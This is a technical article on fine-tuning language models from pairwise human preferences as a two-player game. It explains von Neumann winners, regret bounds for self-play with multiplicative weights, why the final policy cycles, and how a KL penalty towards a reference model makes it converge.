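# Self-play and no-regret learning for fine-tuning language models on human preferences: convergence and guarantees

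## The preference game and its equilibrium

In fine-tuning on human preferences, developers adjust a language model using judgments about which of two responses is better. The usual method converts these judgments into a numerical score for each response and then trains the model to score highly. Newer methods work without a score. They treat each comparison as a round of a two-player game and look for a model that no other model beats more than half the time. Online learning theory, the study of making repeated decisions without knowing what comes next, provides algorithms that find such a model through self-play and theorems on how quickly they find it.

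### Fine-tuning on comparisons

A language model receives a prompt x and samples a response y from a probability distribution called its policy, π. The probability of response y to prompt x is π(y|x). Preference training normally starts from a model already fine-tuned on example answers, and a frozen copy of that model serves as the reference policy, π_ref.

Raters see a prompt with two responses and pick the one they prefer. The preference function P(y ≻ y' | x) is the probability that a randomly chosen rater, either a person or a model standing in for people, prefers y to y' for prompt x. The probabilities P(y ≻ y' | x) and P(y' ≻ y | x) sum to one, and P(y ≻ y | x) = 1/2 by convention. We omit x when discussing a single prompt.

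Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe the standard pipeline, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Its first step fits a reward model, a function r(x, y) that gives each response a score. The fit relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that preference probabilities depend only on differences in score:

P(y ≻ y' | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y')), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

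Equal scores mean an even contest. A lead of one point means a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of two points 88%. Training chooses the scores that make the observed comparisons most probable. The second step trains the policy to maximise its average score minus a penalty, β KL(π ‖ π_ref). The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference, and β sets the price of moving. If the policy can take any shape at all, the best one has a closed form:

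π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β).

A small β lets even a slight difference in score shift a great deal of probability.

Scores on a line cannot go round in a circle. If A outscores B and B outscores C, then A outscores C, and the Bradley–Terry model must predict that raters prefer A to C. Real populations need not oblige, even when every member is perfectly consistent. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, give a small case with three raters and three responses. One rater ranks them 3, 1, 2 from best to worst, another 2, 3, 1, and the last 1, 2, 3. Two of the three raters prefer response 1 to response 2, two prefer 2 to 3, and two prefer 3 to 1. No set of scores reproduces that pattern. (How often such cycles occur in practice is a separate matter, for a later section.)

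### The game

The preference game keeps the pairwise probabilities as they are. Two players each choose a policy, π and π'. Each policy produces a response to the same prompt, and a rater compares the two. The first player's payoff is the probability of winning,

P(π ≻ π') = the average of P(y ≻ y' | x) over prompts x, with y drawn from π and y' from π',

and the second player's payoff is the remainder, 1 − P(π ≻ π'). The payoffs always sum to one, so what one player gains the other loses. The game is also symmetric, because both players have the same policies to choose from and the same rater judges both.

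Does this game have a best policy? Suppose one player has to announce a policy and the other may reply to it. Announcing first looks like a handicap, since the opponent can tailor the reply. Von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 shows that the handicap disappears when players may randomise and the payoff is linear in each player's probabilities. Both conditions hold here. P(π ≻ π') is an average over each policy's responses, hence linear in each, and the number of possible responses is finite if length has a limit. So

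max over π of min over π' of P(π ≻ π') = min over π' of max over π of P(π ≻ π') = v

for some number v, the value of the game.

The game is symmetric, so v = 1/2. Since P(π ≻ π') = 1 − P(π' ≻ π), the left-hand side equals 1 − min_π max_π' P(π' ≻ π). The subtracted term is the right-hand side with π and π' swapped, so it also equals v, and therefore v = 1 − v.

Now take a policy π* that attains the maximum on the left. It wins at least half the time against every rival. If both players use π*, each receives one half, and a player who switches to some other π' receives 1 − P(π* ≻ π'), which is at most one half. Neither player can gain by switching, so π* paired with itself is a Nash equilibrium. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) reaches the same result by a different argument. In a symmetric game, swapping the players'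 policies in any equilibrium gives another equilibrium. Equilibrium strategies in a constant-sum game are also interchangeable, so either policy paired with itself is an equilibrium too. In practice, this means a single trained model can play both sides.

Such a policy is also called a von Neumann winner, a minimax winner or a maximal lottery. *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015) notes that when one response beats every other more than half the time (voting theorists call it a Condorcet winner), the equilibrium is to always give that response. The unpenalised game and unpenalised reward maximisation therefore have the same solution under an exact Bradley–Terry model with one top-scoring response. Their solutions can differ when no Condorcet winner exists.

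With many prompts, a policy that can choose freely at each one can solve each prompt's game separately, but a restricted policy may not be able to. Dudík and colleagues treat whole policies as the moves of a larger game, so the winner is in general a random mixture of policies. Swamy and colleagues assume that the set of policies is convex, meaning that any mixture of policies in the set is also in the set, but this isn't guaranteed for a neural network of fixed size.

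### Three responses in a cycle

The table below compares three possible responses, A, B and C, to one prompt. Each entry is the probability that raters prefer the row's response to the column's.

| | against A | against B | against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. The three probabilities sum to 2.1, slightly more than consistent raters could produce. Any ranking of the responses agrees with at most two of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so the sum could be at most 2 if every rater were consistent. To reach 2.1, at least a tenth of the raters would need cyclic preferences. Noisy raters and AI judges can have them, and the arithmetic of the game is the same whether or not the raters are consistent.

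To find the equilibrium, let a, b and c be the probabilities of the three responses and look for a mixture that exactly ties with each of them. Counting only the excess over one half, the conditions are:

- against A: −0.3b + 0.1c = 0, so c = 3b;
- against B: 0.3a − 0.2c = 0, so a = 2c/3 = 2b;
- against C: −0.1a + 0.2b = 0, which gives a = 2b again.

The probabilities must sum to one, so 6b = 1 and the equilibrium is (a, b, c) = (1/3, 1/6, 1/2). This equilibrium is unique. Against any other equilibrium policy, no response can win more than half the time, and this mixture wins exactly half the time. Since the mixture gives every response positive probability, each response must also win exactly half the time. The other policy therefore satisfies the equations above, which have only one solution.

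Each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. C has the highest probability, one half, because A beats B by the largest margin and C beats A.

### What a Bradley–Terry fit does with the same raters

Suppose developers collect comparisons of responses A, B and C, sampling each pair equally often, and fit a Bradley–Terry reward model with a free score for each response. In the limit of unlimited data, the derivative of the loss with respect to each score is zero at the best fit, so each response's predicted average win rate equals its actual average win rate. Because the predicted average rises with the score, the fitted scores rank the responses by average win rate, as the Borda count voting rule does. Halpern and colleagues prove this and trace the underlying identity back to Zermelo. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) also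 treats the link to the Borda ranking as known.

A wins 60% of the time on average against the other two responses, and B and C each win 45%. The fit gives A a score of log 1.5, about 0.405, and B and C a score of 0. The reward model therefore predicts that A beats B 60% of the time (raters prefer A 80% of the time), that B and C are even (raters prefer B 70% of the time), and that A beats C 60% of the time. The last prediction has the wrong winner, since raters prefer C to A 60% of the time.

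Policy training then magnifies the error. With a uniform reference policy and β = 0.1, the closed form above gives A a probability of about 97%. This probability approaches 100% as β approaches zero.

The ranking also depends on which responses are in the data. Munos and colleagues prove that whenever the Bradley–Terry model cannot match the preferences exactly, changing the sampling distribution can change the fitted score differences. In the example, if both responses in each comparison come from a model that answers A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each, the average win rates become 52% for A, 28% for B and 56% for C. C now ranks first, even though the raters are the same. If the responses come from the equilibrium policy, all three averages are exactly one half, so the fitted reward is the same for all three and gives no signal for changing the policy.

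Some pipelines replace the rater proportions with a single majority label for each pair before fitting. Halpern and colleagues point out that this changes the rule to the Copeland rule, which counts majority contests won. A, B and C each win one contest, so they tie. Swamy and colleagues liken reward modelling in general to picking a Copeland winner, but the Borda result exactly describes fits to the full proportions.

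### Measuring the distance from equilibrium

A policy's exploitability is the amount by which its strongest rival's win rate exceeds one half:

exploitability(π) = max over π' of P(π' ≻ π) − 1/2.

It is zero for an equilibrium policy and positive for every other. The duality gap compares the best any rival can do against π with the worst π can do against any rival:

gap(π) = max over π' of P(π' ≻ π) − min over π' of P(π ≻ π').

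In a symmetric game, the same rival determines both terms, so the gap is exactly twice the exploitability. Because the payoff is linear in the rival's probabilities, some rival that always gives the same response is at least as strong as any other. The example has only three such rivals to check.

| Policy | Strongest rival | Rival's win rate | Exploitability | Duality gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
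| Always A | C | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Always B | A | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Always C | B | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| A, B, C equally | A | 0.567 | 0.067 | 0.133 |
| (1/3, 1/6, 1/2) | all tie | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

Always answering A has a duality gap of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, the smallest of any deterministic policy here, so the Bradley–Terry fit to evenly sampled data chose the best single response. The fit to data dominated by A would have chosen C, which has a gap of 0.4. Choosing uniformly at random among the three responses gives a smaller gap than either.

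### The regularised game

RLHF ties the policy to a reference, and most game-based methods do the same. Munos and colleagues give two reasons: a learned preference model is more accurate on responses like those in its training data, and developers may want to stay near a policy they already know to be safe. In the regularised game each player pays for its own distance from π_ref:

P_β(π ≻ π') = P(π ≻ π') − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) + β KL(π' ‖ π_ref).

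The second player's penalty appears with a plus sign because it benefits the first player. The two payoffs still sum to one and the game is still symmetric, but P_β is no longer a probability because it can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. Exploitability and the duality gap are defined as before, with P_β in place of P.

Munos and colleagues prove that for any β above zero this game has exactly one equilibrium. An equilibrium exists by a generalisation of the minimax theorem, because the penalty makes the payoff concave in π and convex in π'. To show that it is unique, suppose π₁ and π₂ are both equilibrium policies, so each is the best reply to itself. Under the KL-penalised objective, playing π₂ against π₁ instead of the best reply π₁ lowers the payoff by exactly β KL(π₂ ‖ π₁). So π₂ earns 1/2 − β KL(π₂ ‖ π₁) against π₁, and by the same reasoning π₁ earns 1/2 − β KL(π₁ ‖ π₂) against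 π₂. These two payoffs must sum to one, so both divergences are zero and the policies are equal.

The original game may not have a unique equilibrium, because ties can produce many. A unique equilibrium makes it much easier to prove that a sequence of policies converges.

Being its own best reply also gives the regularised equilibrium a recognisable form:

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp(P(y ≻ π | x)/β),

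where P(y ≻ π | x) is the win rate of response y against the policy itself. This is the RLHF formula with that win rate in place of the reward. The policy appears on both sides, so finding it takes an iterative method. For A, B and C with a uniform reference and β = 0.1, the solution is roughly (0.437, 0.196, 0.366). A rival who always answers A beats this policy 52.2% of the time in the original game, so the penalty costs about 0.022 in exploitability. A smaller β brings the solution closer to (1/3, 1/6, 1/2), and a very large one pins it to the reference.

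With a constraint or a penalty in force, regularised RLHF and the regularised game are different objectives, even when the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right and so no preferences are cyclic. Munos and colleagues give an example with three responses whose true scores are 0, log 9 and log 2, allowing only policies that give the first response twice the probability of the second. The highest average score comes from mixing the first two in proportions 2/3 and 1/3, which averages 0.73 against the third response's 0.69. Yet raters prefer the third response to that mixture, though only by a tiny margin, 50 times in 99. The third response beats the first often enough to make up for losing to the second. The second response's large lead raises the mixture's average score, but each win counts equally towards the win rate, however large the lead.

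### Scales and symbols

Guarantees from different papers are hard to compare because the papers use different payoff scales and different definitions of an approximate equilibrium. Munos and colleagues use win probabilities between 0 and 1, as do Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) in *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*. Dudík and colleagues and Swamy and colleagues rescale the win probability P to 2P − 1, which gives payoffs between −1 and 1. Together, these differences can change the reported error of the same policy by a factor of four. For example, the policy that always answers A has an error of 0.1 by the measure of Tiapkin and colleagues with the penalty set to zero, 0.2 by the definition of Dudík and colleagues, and 0.4 by the duality gap that Swamy and colleagues use on the wider scale.

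Notation for the penalty weight also varies. Munos and colleagues write it as τ and use β for a mixing parameter in one of their algorithms. Tiapkin and colleagues write the weight as β, while Halpern and colleagues use β for its inverse, so a larger β ties the policy less closely to the reference. The weight changes with the payoff scale too. A weight of β on the scale from 0 to 1 corresponds to 2β on the scale from −1 to 1. From here on, P is a win probability between 0 and 1, β is the weight on the KL penalty, and the duality gap is twice the exploitability.

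### Where the idea comes from

Germain Kreweras proposed the equilibrium in 1965 as a lottery by which a group could choose, and Peter Fishburn arrived at the same rule independently in 1984. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, 2015) sets out the history and the theory. Dudík and colleagues applied the idea to machine learning in 2015 with contextual dueling bandits, problems in which a learner sees some context (such as a search query), tries two actions and learns only which one the user preferred. They coined the name "von Neumann winner" and proposed finding it by running two copies of a no-regret algorithm against each other. Munos and colleagues applied the game to language models in December 2023, added the penalty towards a reference policy, and called the approach Nash learning from human feedback. In January 2024, Swamy and colleagues introduced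 Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO), which they tested on simulated control tasks, not on text. They proved that one learner playing against its own current policy obtains the same guarantee as two copies, so only one model has to be trained and kept in memory, instead of the two that earlier methods needed.

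## Why self-play with a no-regret learner finds the equilibrium on average

The game between A, B and C takes only a few lines of algebra to solve, but a language model has far too many possible responses for that. Training methods instead approach the equilibrium by repeated play, in which the policy plays against an opponent, shifts probability towards the responses that did well, and plays again. The oldest guarantee for this procedure comes from online learning and covers the average of all the policies that training produces, but not the last one.

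### Regret

*A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting* (Freund and Schapire, 1995) describes a gambler who keeps losing at the races and decides to let his friends bet for him. Before each race, he divides a fixed stake among them. His regret is how much worse off he ends the season than if he had given every stake to the friend who turned out to be luckiest, and he wants to keep it small.

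In the preference game, the responses take the place of the friends. In round t the learner plays a policy π_t against some opponent ρ_t, and always answering y would have earned P(y ≻ ρ_t). After T rounds,

Reg(T) = max over y of Σ_t P(y ≻ ρ_t) − Σ_t P(π_t ≻ ρ_t).

A no-regret learner has average regret, Reg(T)/T, that tends to zero whatever the opponent does. This is a modest standard because it compares the learner with the best fixed response, not with the best reply to each round. Suppose an opponent alternates between A and B. A player who knew each move in advance would answer C, then A, and win 70% of the time. The best fixed response is A, which wins 65% of the time, so a learner that averages 65% has no regret.

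### Multiplicative weights

Freund and Schapire's algorithm, Hedge, is the best-known way to meet this standard. It generalises a method of Littlestone and Warmuth and also goes by the name multiplicative weights. After each round it multiplies every response's probability by the exponential of its payoff and rescales:

π_{t+1}(y) = π_t(y) exp(η P(y ≻ ρ_t)) / Z_t,

where the step size η sets how far one round moves the policy and Z_t makes the probabilities sum to one.

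Each round of multiplicative weights chooses the policy π that maximises η P(π ≻ ρ_t) − KL(π ‖ π_t), which is the payoff against the latest opponent, scaled by η, minus a penalty for moving away from the current policy. This is mirror descent with KL divergence. The objective has the same form as the RLHF objective, with the win rate as the reward, the current policy as the reference and β = 1/η. Each round is therefore equivalent to a round of RLHF with a strong KL penalty, after which the reward and the reference both change.

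The regret bound takes three steps. Write u_t(y) for P(y ≻ ρ_t).

1. Payoffs lie between 0 and 1, so Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for bounded quantities, gives ln Z_t ≤ η P(π_t ≻ ρ_t) + η²/8.
2. Chaining the updates gives π_{T+1}(y) = π_1(y) exp(η Σ_t u_t(y)) / (Z_1 ⋯ Z_T). A probability is at most one, so η Σ_t u_t(y) ≤ ln(1/π_1(y)) + Σ_t ln Z_t.
3. Putting the first line into the second and dividing by η bounds the regret against any response y by ln(1/π_1(y))/η + ηT/8.

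If the learner starts with equal probability on N responses, the first term is ln N/η. That term is the price of starting in ignorance, and it shrinks with larger steps. The second is the price of reacting to each round, and it grows with them. The best compromise is η = √(8 ln N / T), which gives

Reg(T) ≤ √(T ln N / 2).

Textbooks often prove a weaker bound. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) derives √(2T ln N), which is twice as large, and leaves the tighter analysis as an exercise. The best step size depends on T, but a learner that does not know T in advance can use steps that shrink as 1/√t. *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (2018) gives the bound √(T ln N) for such a schedule. The same paper restates the known result that no algorithm can improve on the growth rate √(T ln N) against every possible sequence of payoffs.

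### From regret to equilibrium

Now let the policy be its own opponent, so that ρ_t = π_t. By symmetry a policy playing itself wins exactly half the time, so the learner's total payoff over T rounds is T/2 whatever it does. Let π̄ be the average policy, the one that picks a round t uniformly at random and answers with π_t. Because the payoff is linear in the opponent's probabilities, P(y ≻ π̄) is the average of P(y ≻ π_t) over the rounds. Therefore

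exploitability(π̄) = max over y of P(y ≻ π̄) − 1/2 = Reg(T)/T ≤ √(ln N / (2T)).

If some response could beat the average policy by a clear margin, then always giving that response would have beaten the opponents in training by the same margin on average. The learner would then have substantial regret, so no response can beat a no-regret learner's average policy by a clear margin.

This argument also proves that a symmetric equilibrium exists, without using von Neumann's minimax theorem. It produces policies with arbitrarily small exploitability, and a limit of such policies has exploitability zero. Freund and Schapire (1996) had proved the minimax theorem in this way in *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting*. They ran multiplicative weights against an opponent that made the most damaging reply in every round, and showed that the two players' average strategies approximately solve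 the game. Their later paper *Adaptive Game Playing Using Multiplicative Weights* gave an analysis based on KL divergence.

Fictitious play, an older procedure that George Brown introduced in 1951, also converges to equilibrium on average. Each player gives the best reply to the average of everything the opponent has played so far. Munos and colleagues describe a version that uses policies in place of moves, and its average converges to equilibrium too. Multiplicative weights is a softened version of fictitious play. From a uniform start, the update gives π_{t+1}(y) ∝ exp(ηt P(y ≻ π̄_t)), where π̄_t is the average of the first t policies. Fictitious play puts all its probability on the response with the highest win rate against that average, while multiplicative weights favours responses with higher win rates, more strongly as t grows.

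### One learner in place of two

Swamy and colleagues show in Lemma 2.1 that a symmetric equilibrium exists, as discussed in the previous section. In Theorem 2.3, they show that if a single no-regret learner trains against its own current policy, its average policy is an approximate equilibrium with error at most 2Reg(T)/T.

The proof uses the older result for two learners that train against each other. Two copies of the learner start from the same policy and share any random numbers the algorithm uses. Because one player's gain is the other's loss and the same rater judges both, the copies face identical losses in the first round and make identical updates. They therefore stay identical in every later round, which makes the second copy redundant.

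The error of 2Reg(T)/T is equivalent to the Reg(T)/T above. On Swamy and colleagues' scale, the error is four times the exploitability and the regret is twice the regret above, so dividing both sides by four gives the earlier result.

The theorem applies to any no-regret algorithm, including plain gradient descent on the probabilities. Swamy and colleagues also give a version for responses built in H steps, as when a language model writes token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one). This version runs a separate copy of multiplicative weights after every possible beginning of a response, and each copy learns from the expected win rate of the finished response. With K possible tokens, the error after T rounds is at most 8H√(ln K / T), so the number of rounds needed to reach a given error grows with the square of the response length. Treating each whole response as one move gives linear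 growth, since ln N is H ln K for N possible responses.

Their other result concerns games with a clear winner. If one response beats every other at least 1/2 + m of the time, and none of the others beats another more often than 1/2 + m, the error of the average falls roughly as N ln T/(mT), which is almost 1/T rather than 1/√T. A more general version allows a group of near-equal winners. Swamy and colleagues present this as the case in which an underlying reward explains the preferences, but the condition is stricter than that, and one very bad response can violate it. With Bradley–Terry scores of 1, 0.5 and −5, for example, the best response beats the second 62% of the time, while the second beats the third more than 99% of the time.

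The conclusion still holds for exact Bradley–Terry preferences, because the top-scoring response then has a higher win rate than any other response against every opponent. Its probability rises in every round, and the probability of every other response relative to it shrinks exponentially, so both the final policy and the average policy converge. However, the fast bound contains a factor of N, while the ordinary bound contains only the square root of ln N. For text, N is so large that the fast bound gives no useful guarantee within any feasible number of rounds.

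### How many rounds

Solving √(ln N / (2T)) = ε for T gives T = ln N/(2ε²), and the matching step size is η = 4ε. For an exploitability of 0.01, meaning no rival wins more than 51% of the time, the learner should use a step size of 0.04. This corresponds to β = 25 in RLHF, a penalty too heavy for the win rates to move the policy far in one round.

| Strongest rival to guard against | Logarithmic term | Rounds for 0.05 | Rounds for 0.01 |
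|---|---|---|---|
| Any of 3 responses | 1.1 | 220 | 5,500 |
| Any 20-token string, 50,000-token vocabulary | 216 | 43,000 | 1.1 million |
| A response with reference probability 10⁻¹² | 27.6 | 5,500 | 138,000 |
| A group of responses with total reference probability 1/1,000 | 6.9 | 1,400 | 35,000 |

The bound on the number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the number of possible responses. There are about 10⁹⁴ strings of 20 tokens, but the bound for them is only about 200 times the bound for three responses. The method is still impractical because each round requires the win rate of every possible string, and the bound for 500-token responses is about 27 million rounds.

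The last two rows of the table use a better starting point. Almost all strings of tokens are gibberish, so a uniform start wastes most of its probability. Freund and Schapire let the initial weights act as a prior: regret against a response depends on the logarithm of one over its initial probability, as in step 3 above. Averaging step 2 over a whole rival policy π' instead of a single response gives the more general form. If training starts at π_ref, regret against π' is at most

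KL(π' ‖ π_ref)/η + ηT/8.

With a suitable step size, no rival within KL distance D of the reference can then beat the average policy by more than √(D/(2T)). If a rival draws only from some group of responses, in the same proportions as the reference, D is the logarithm of one over the group's total probability under the reference. The group might be every way of phrasing one good answer, which is why the last row needs fewer rounds than the row above it. The guarantee is weaker, though, because D is large for a response that the reference model would almost never give, and such a response may beat the average policy by more than the stated margin.

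All these counts are worst-case upper limits. The regret bound holds even against an opponent who knows the algorithm and tries to defeat it, whereas the opponent in self-play is a copy that changes predictably, in small steps. Learners that exploit this do better. Munos and colleagues cite work since 2011 in which the error of the average falls as 1/T. *A Horizon-Independent Regret Bound for Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games* (Ha, 2026) proves that a small change to Hedge, which predicts the next payoffs from the latest ones, keeps each player's regret below a constant however long play lasts, even in games with many players. The proof does not give the size of the constant or how it grows with the number of responses, so it cannot replace the figures in the table.

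### What the proof takes for granted

The proof assumes that the learner knows the exact win rate of every response against the current policy. With three responses, that requires three pairwise probabilities. Text has too many possible responses to list or compare, and estimating a single win rate to within about 0.01 takes about 2,500 comparisons. Sampled comparisons therefore need a different analysis, which a later section gives. Small systematic errors have a limited effect. If a preference model's win rates are off by at most e, the average policy's exploitability rises by at most 2e, because the model can overstate the learner's win rate by e in each round and understate the best rival's by another e.

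The bound also assumes exact updates. Multiplicative weights adjusts each response's probability independently, apart from the rescaling that makes the probabilities sum to one. A tabular policy allows this because it has a separate adjustable number for every prompt and response. A neural network shares its parameters, so a gradient step that makes one response more likely also changes the probabilities of other responses, including responses to other prompts. The bound applies to each prompt separately and requires the learner to update that prompt's table entries in every round, so it gives no guarantee for a prompt that never came up in training.

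The average must also be a policy that someone can use. Swamy and colleagues ensure this by assuming that the set of policies is convex, so any average of them is also in the set. Tables of probabilities meet this assumption, since the average of two tables is another table.

### The final policy circles

In the game between A, B and C, the last model that training produces is the wrong one to keep, although developers normally deploy it. The table below starts from equal probabilities and applies multiplicative weights with η = 5, a step chosen to be large so that a full loop fits into about twenty rounds. In the first round, A wins 56.7% of the time against the uniform policy, while B and C each win 46.7%. A's probability therefore grows by a factor of e^0.5, or 1.65, relative to each of theirs, and rises from 0.333 to 0.452.

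| Round | A | B | C | KL distance from equilibrium | Exploitability of this policy | Exploitability of the average so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.087 | 0.067 | 0.067 |
| 2 | 0.452 | 0.274 | 0.274 | 0.116 | 0.055 | 0.061 |
| 3 | 0.572 | 0.176 | 0.251 | 0.154 | 0.028 | 0.050 |
| 5 | 0.623 | 0.046 | 0.332 | 0.212 | 0.053 | 0.026 |
| 9 | 0.251 | 0.015 | 0.734 | 0.306 | 0.071 | 0.025 |
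| 13 | 0.057 | 0.136 | 0.807 | 0.385 | 0.144 | 0.017 |
| 17 | 0.127 | 0.727 | 0.146 | 0.691 | 0.203 | 0.016 |
| 21 | 0.934 | 0.030 | 0.036 | 1.258 | 0.087 | 0.021 |

A beats B and drives it out. C loses to B, so once B is gone, C overtakes A. C's dominance then lets B recover, which brings A back, and A reaches 93% in the second cycle. The distance from the equilibrium grows in every round, even in the first few, when a drop in exploitability from 0.067 to 0.028 makes training look like progress.

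That growth is a theorem. Let π* be an equilibrium that gives every response some probability. Every response wins exactly half the time against π*, so π* wins exactly half the time against any policy. Taking logarithms of the update and averaging them under π* gives

KL(π* ‖ π_{t+1}) − KL(π* ‖ π_t) = ln Z_t − η P(π* ≻ π_t) = ln Σ_y π_t(y) exp(η P(y ≻ π_t)) − η/2.

By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. Applying this to the sum on the right gives the lower bound η Σ_y π_t(y) P(y ≻ π_t), which equals η P(π_t ≻ π_t) = η/2. So the difference is never negative, and it is zero only if every response has the same win rate against π_t, in which case π_t is an equilibrium.

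Bailey and Piliouras (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, proved this result for two-player games in general, including with decreasing step sizes, with different step sizes for the two players, and for related algorithms such as gradient descent. Cheung (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games*, independently reached the same conclusion for fixed step sizes. Unless play starts at an equilibrium, it eventually leaves every region in which all the probabilities stay above some fixed level. Play drifts outward because the steps are discrete. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (2017) studies the limit of infinitely small steps, in which the policy keeps a constant distance from the equilibrium and repeatedly returns close to where it started. A discrete update moves along the tangent of that orbit and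 lands slightly outside it.

Small steps slow the drift but don't bring the policy any closer to the equilibrium. With η = 0.04 and 5,500 rounds, the setting that guarantees the average policy an exploitability of at most 0.01, the current policy makes about three and a half loops, and its KL distance from the equilibrium ends roughly a tenth higher than it began. The final policy's exploitability ranges from about 0.02 to 0.09, depending on where in the loop training stops, while the average policy's is below 0.004. The average does need small steps, because at a fixed η the bound on its exploitability is ln N/(ηT) + η/8, which never falls below η/8 however long training lasts. Cheung notes that the standard analysis leaves open whether the average converges at all at a fixed η.

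How much of this carries over to language models depends on their equilibria, none of which gives weight to every string of tokens. Bailey and Piliouras cover that case too. They show that responses that no equilibrium gives weight to lose all their probability over time, while the policy drifts away from equilibrium among the responses that remain. If only one response remains, the final policy converges. Cycling is therefore a problem for prompts where the equilibrium has to mix several responses.

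Sampling makes matters worse for those prompts. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (Bailey, Nagarajan and Piliouras, 2021) studies players who see payoffs against one sampled move of the opponent instead of the opponent's whole policy. Chance pushes these players off the equilibrium even if they start exactly there. They eventually spend almost all their time near pure strategies, like a model that gives one response nearly every time, although their averages still approach the equilibrium. Cheung also found that when the only equilibrium uses every response and the steps are small enough, at least two of the probabilities repeatedly fall arbitrarily close to zero and recover. The recovery relies on exact updates. A language model that learns only from its own samples would stop producing a response long before its probability fell that low, and would then have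 no comparisons from which to learn that the response had become good again.

Swamy and colleagues saw the difference between the path and the average when they trained a simulated four-legged robot with a cyclic preference over where it finished on a plane. Each finishing position lost to positions in the 45-degree slice ahead of it, and within a slice, positions further from the centre won. By symmetry, the equilibrium spreads the finishing positions evenly over all directions. During training, the robot's finishing position moved round in full circles, so its behaviour matched the equilibrium on average but favoured a particular direction at any one moment.

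The KL distance is a stricter measure than exploitability, which is why the two can move in opposite directions in the early rounds. A small KL distance still implies small exploitability. *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?* (2026) gives the inequality for general two-player games, which becomes exploitability ≤ √(KL/2) when a policy plays itself. Later sections describe methods that shrink this distance by penalizing divergence from a reference model or by changing the update.

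### What it would take to deploy the average

Using the average policy means keeping every policy that training produced. To answer a prompt, the system picks one of the T saved models at random and lets it write the whole response. A model with 7 billion parameters takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes each, so 5,500 copies need 77 terabytes, and the 1.1 million copies for 20-token strings need about 15,000 terabytes. Serving the mixture is a bigger problem than storing it. Servers keep one set of weights in fast memory and use it to answer many users at once, but with a mixture they would have to load a different model for almost every request. Munos and colleagues give this difficulty as a main reason to look for algorithms whose final policy converges.

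Picking a new model for each token would be no easier, and it would produce a different policy. Suppose one saved model always writes "cats purr" and another always writes "dogs bark", and each adds its own second word regardless of the first. Their mixture produces each sentence half the time. Picking a new model for each word would also produce "cats bark" and "dogs purr", which neither model would write.

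Averaging the networks' weights into a single model does not produce the average policy, because the response probabilities are not a linear function of the weights. This is true even of a network whose only weights are a score for each of three responses, with probabilities proportional to the exponentials of the scores. If one such network has probabilities (0.89, 0.01, 0.10) and another has (0.01, 0.89, 0.10), an even mixture gives (0.45, 0.45, 0.10). Averaging the scores is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the probabilities and rescaling, which gives (0.33, 0.33, 0.35). The third response becomes the most likely, even though each network gives it only a tenth of the time. Deep networks have a further problem, because two networks can compute the same function with their internal units in a different order. Averaging their weights then combines mismatched units, and the resulting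 network no longer computes that function.

When networks differ only slightly, averaging their weights gives nearly the same policy as mixing their policies. Munos and colleagues rely on this in Nash-EMA, where the opponent is a network whose weights are an exponential moving average of past weights, so recent versions count most. They describe this network as a first-order approximation to a mixture of past policies. On a summarisation task with a large language model as judge, they compared the averaged network with the final one at two averaging rates. The judge preferred the averaged network 66% of the time at the slower rate and 48% at the faster rate. At both rates, the averaged network lost to the best model in the study, which came from an algorithm designed for last-iterate convergence.

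Developers could also train one new network to imitate samples from the mixture. This produces a single model, but it requires another round of training, adds any errors the imitation introduces, and means storing the old models or their outputs until training is done. Swamy and colleagues' theorem covers an algorithm that returns the mixture, but not the simpler version they ran in their experiments, which returns the single policy that did best on validation data.

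## Tying both players to a reference model so that the final policy converges

Without a penalty, the final policy cycles because old payoffs keep their full weight. A response that won often 1,000 rounds ago stays common long after the opposing policy has adapted to it. A KL penalty on both players makes the weight of old payoffs fade, so the final policy can converge to the equilibrium of the regularised game. This equilibrium differs from that of the original game by an amount that depends on the penalty's strength, β.

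### How the penalty changes the update

Mirror descent on the regularised game moves the policy towards responses that beat the current policy, as multiplicative weights does, and also down the slope of the penalty. In log-probabilities the update is

log π_{t+1}(y) = (1 − ηβ) log π_t(y) + ηβ log π_ref(y) + η P(y ≻ π_t) + c,

where c is the same for every response and makes the probabilities sum to one. The payoff term, η P(y ≻ π_t), is the one in multiplicative weights. The first term is also familiar, but multiplicative weights keeps the whole of log π_t(y), while here a fraction ηβ of it disappears in each round. The second term replaces that fraction with the reference model's log-probability.

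If training starts at the reference, chaining the updates gives

log (π_t(y)/π_ref(y)) = η Σ_s (1 − ηβ)^{t−1−s} P(y ≻ π_s) + c, summing over the rounds s before t.

A payoff's weight therefore shrinks geometrically with age, halving about every 173 rounds when η = 0.04 and β = 0.1. The weights add up to at most 1/(ηβ), and two win rates differ by at most one, so training can change the odds between two responses by a factor of at most e^(1/β), or about 22,000 for β = 0.1. Without the penalty there is no such limit, so probabilities can fall arbitrarily close to zero.

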